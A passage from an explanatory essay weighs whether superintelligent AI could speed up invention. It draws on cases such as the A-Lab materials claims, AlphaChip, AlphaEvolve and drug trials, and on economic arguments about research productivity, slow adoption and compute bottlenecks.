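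A few months later a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop went through the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The software had misread many of the patterns. The predictions also didn't account for different elements sharing the same positions in a crystal, as they often do, and many of the "new" compounds were probably disordered versions of known ones.

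On the same day, Google DeepMind had announced an even larger result, a list of about 380,000 crystals that its GNoME system predicted to be stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

The A-Lab couldn't judge whether its own results were reliable, and a more intelligent system might well have been able to. Its experiments took only 17 days, so their speed can't explain its trouble. This case therefore supports Kelly's objection about missing mental ingredients, at least for the AI of 2023, but gives little support to his objection about the physical world. Even with a genuinely new compound, a battery maker would still have needed to know whether it would last for years and whether a factory could produce it cheaply.

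### Chips, software and proofs

Chip designs are quicker to check, because engineers can simulate a circuit accurately before making it. In April 2020 researchers at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip. It places them one at a time and gets a higher reward for shorter wires and less congestion. It could produce a layout in under six hours, a job they said took human experts months.

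Google has used the method on its own AI chips, starting with the TPU v5e, which became available in 2023. The company says AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% less wire than its engineers' layouts on that chip, and 6.2% less on a 2024 chip. Academic researchers who tried to reproduce the method in 2023 found that older techniques did as well or better. Google replied that they had left out a step the method depends on, training on earlier chips. Google uses the method despite this dispute, but it improved only one step of a design process that still took years.

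Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve allows a closer comparison, since the same system worked on both hardware and software. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Engineers could test the rule in a simulator and then install it, and by May 2025 it had been recovering about 0.7% of the company's computing power for over a year. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary parts from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but in May 2025 that improvement was not yet in use because it had to be built into a new chip.

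Mathematics is faster still, since a program can check a proof without physical experiments. So the speed at which AI has solved open mathematical problems is good evidence that thinking was the main constraint in that field. This doesn't show much about medicine, where thinking takes up a small part of the time.

### From a working invention to one in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main delay comes after an invention works. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. Prospect reports that one of their reasons is safety, which they have studied by looking at hospitals' attempts to predict illness with AI. In one well-known failure, Epic sold hundreds of American hospitals a program for predicting sepsis,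 a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it missed two thirds of cases.

Hospitals had good reason to become cautious after that. But adoption isn't slow everywhere. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release, and Google could install AlphaEvolve's rule without asking anyone outside the company. Adoption tends to be slow where mistakes can do serious harm and the people who would be harmed have to agree. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts their points about reliability and slow-moving institutions but argues that they understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears more on when people will benefit than on how much a superintelligence could invent.

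In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Much of what makes a technology work, he says, is know-how that exists only in people's routines. Foreign delegations travelled to Ford's factories because no blueprint contained what they needed, and rivals found Toyota's methods hard to copy for the same reason. General Motors ran a plant jointly with Toyota from 1984, where it could watch every step, but still took more than a decade to get similar results in its own factories.

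That shows that practical knowledge spreads slowly between people, who learn it by doing. A robot that had learned it could pass it to every other robot of the same design in an afternoon. But the first robot would still need somewhere to practise, and Frey doubts that workers or European privacy law would allow anyone to record everything that happens in a factory.

Frey also argues that people will have to take responsibility for what AI systems recommend. This is plausible for medicines and aircraft, where somebody has to answer for a failure. But he is arguing against the idea that people will become unnecessary. A system could need human partners at several points and still produce far more inventions than those people would have without it.

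Frey also cites an amateur who learned in 2023 to beat one of the best Go programs by steering it into strange positions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect such gaps to last. They define intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment and, like Kelly, reject any single scale for it. An AI may have insights beyond any person's and also make mistakes that few people would, sometimes in the same field. Brilliant performance on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of ability at others.

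The A-Lab fits this description well, since it ran a laboratory day and night and then misread the results. In If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence has no single scale, but they disagree with people who find this reassuring, because animal intelligence has no single scale either and people still far outclass chimpanzees. Their reply works if the machine's weaknesses are minor or if people can cover them. It works less well if the machine is bad at an essential step, such as recognising a failed experiment, and people would take as long to do that step as to do the research themselves.

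### Each advance takes more research

An increase in research may also produce less progress than one might expect. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in various fields by dividing the rate of progress by the amount of research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

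They describe this with a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from given inputs, and *β* describes how quickly progress gets harder. For the American economy, they estimate *β* at about 3.1.

Suppose technology is growing at 1.7% a year and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 1,000. Growth is at first 1,000 times as fast, then slows as the easier advances run out. By the time growth is back to 1.7%, *A*^3.1 has risen 1,000-fold, so the level of technology, *A*, has risen about ninefold. That would have taken about 130 years at the old rate. With the extra research effort, the equation gives 19 years, and the first 65 years' worth of progress takes seven months.

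Falling research productivity is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. It would make a burst of invention fade, but the burst could be very large first. The seven months shouldn't be taken literally, however, because Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which pays for laboratories as well as people. A thousandfold rise would mean 1,000 times as many instruments and trials as well as 1,000 times as much thought. The equation also has no minimum time for an experiment.

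The same dispute applies to AI research. If AI systems improve AI, each better system could speed up the next round. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available data that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The usual objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power, so a million extra researchers with no extra chips would mostly be waiting to run them. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thought can probably replace computing power in AI research more easily than it replaces other inputs elsewhere in the economy, and that the shortage may not slow progress until late in the process.

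How much this matters depends on ρ in the economists' formula for combining ingredients. If thought and computing power have equal weight and computing power is fixed, unlimited thought raises output at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2 and fourfold when it is −0.5. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the relationship from ten years of data on four leading AI companies. They found that thought easily replaces computing power in one version of their model, but hardly does in another that allows for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

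### The premise each side needs

The affirmative case depends most on the physical half of the second premise, that a system can use reasoning to avoid slow experiments or can get enough of them done. AlphaFold shows that this can happen on a huge scale when the right data exist. Chips and software need few slow experiments because simulation is already good. Rentosertib is at the opposite extreme because most of its timetable consists of human trials, which reasoning has not yet replaced. The most promising way to get more drugs is to reduce the number that fail, and so far AI has done that in phase 1 but not in phase 2.

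Kelly's argument depends on slow experiments limiting how much a superintelligence invents, not just how soon. The cases support him on timing but not on quantity, because experiments can run side by side and better ideas make more of them succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on institutions staying slow even when an invention is plainly valuable, which is more likely for a medicine than for a program that runs inside one company. Frey's argument depends on machines remaining unable to acquire practical know-how, and none of these cases tests that, because people did nearly all the manufacturing.

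Hardly anyone has examined the fourth premise for specific technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for debating at length how capable AI will become and then assuming that nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft will follow within a year or two. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, so the forecast should depend on the technology. Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. It found only one public example that does this explicitly, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system built by robots, which he calculates could double in size within weeks.

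Such estimates can work when the physics is known. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not. He was right, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. A superintelligence could presumably have done his calculation in moments and shortened those 41 years. To estimate by how much, someone would have to study the period's engines, fuels and test flights and determine which delays occurred because nobody had thought of the necessary idea.
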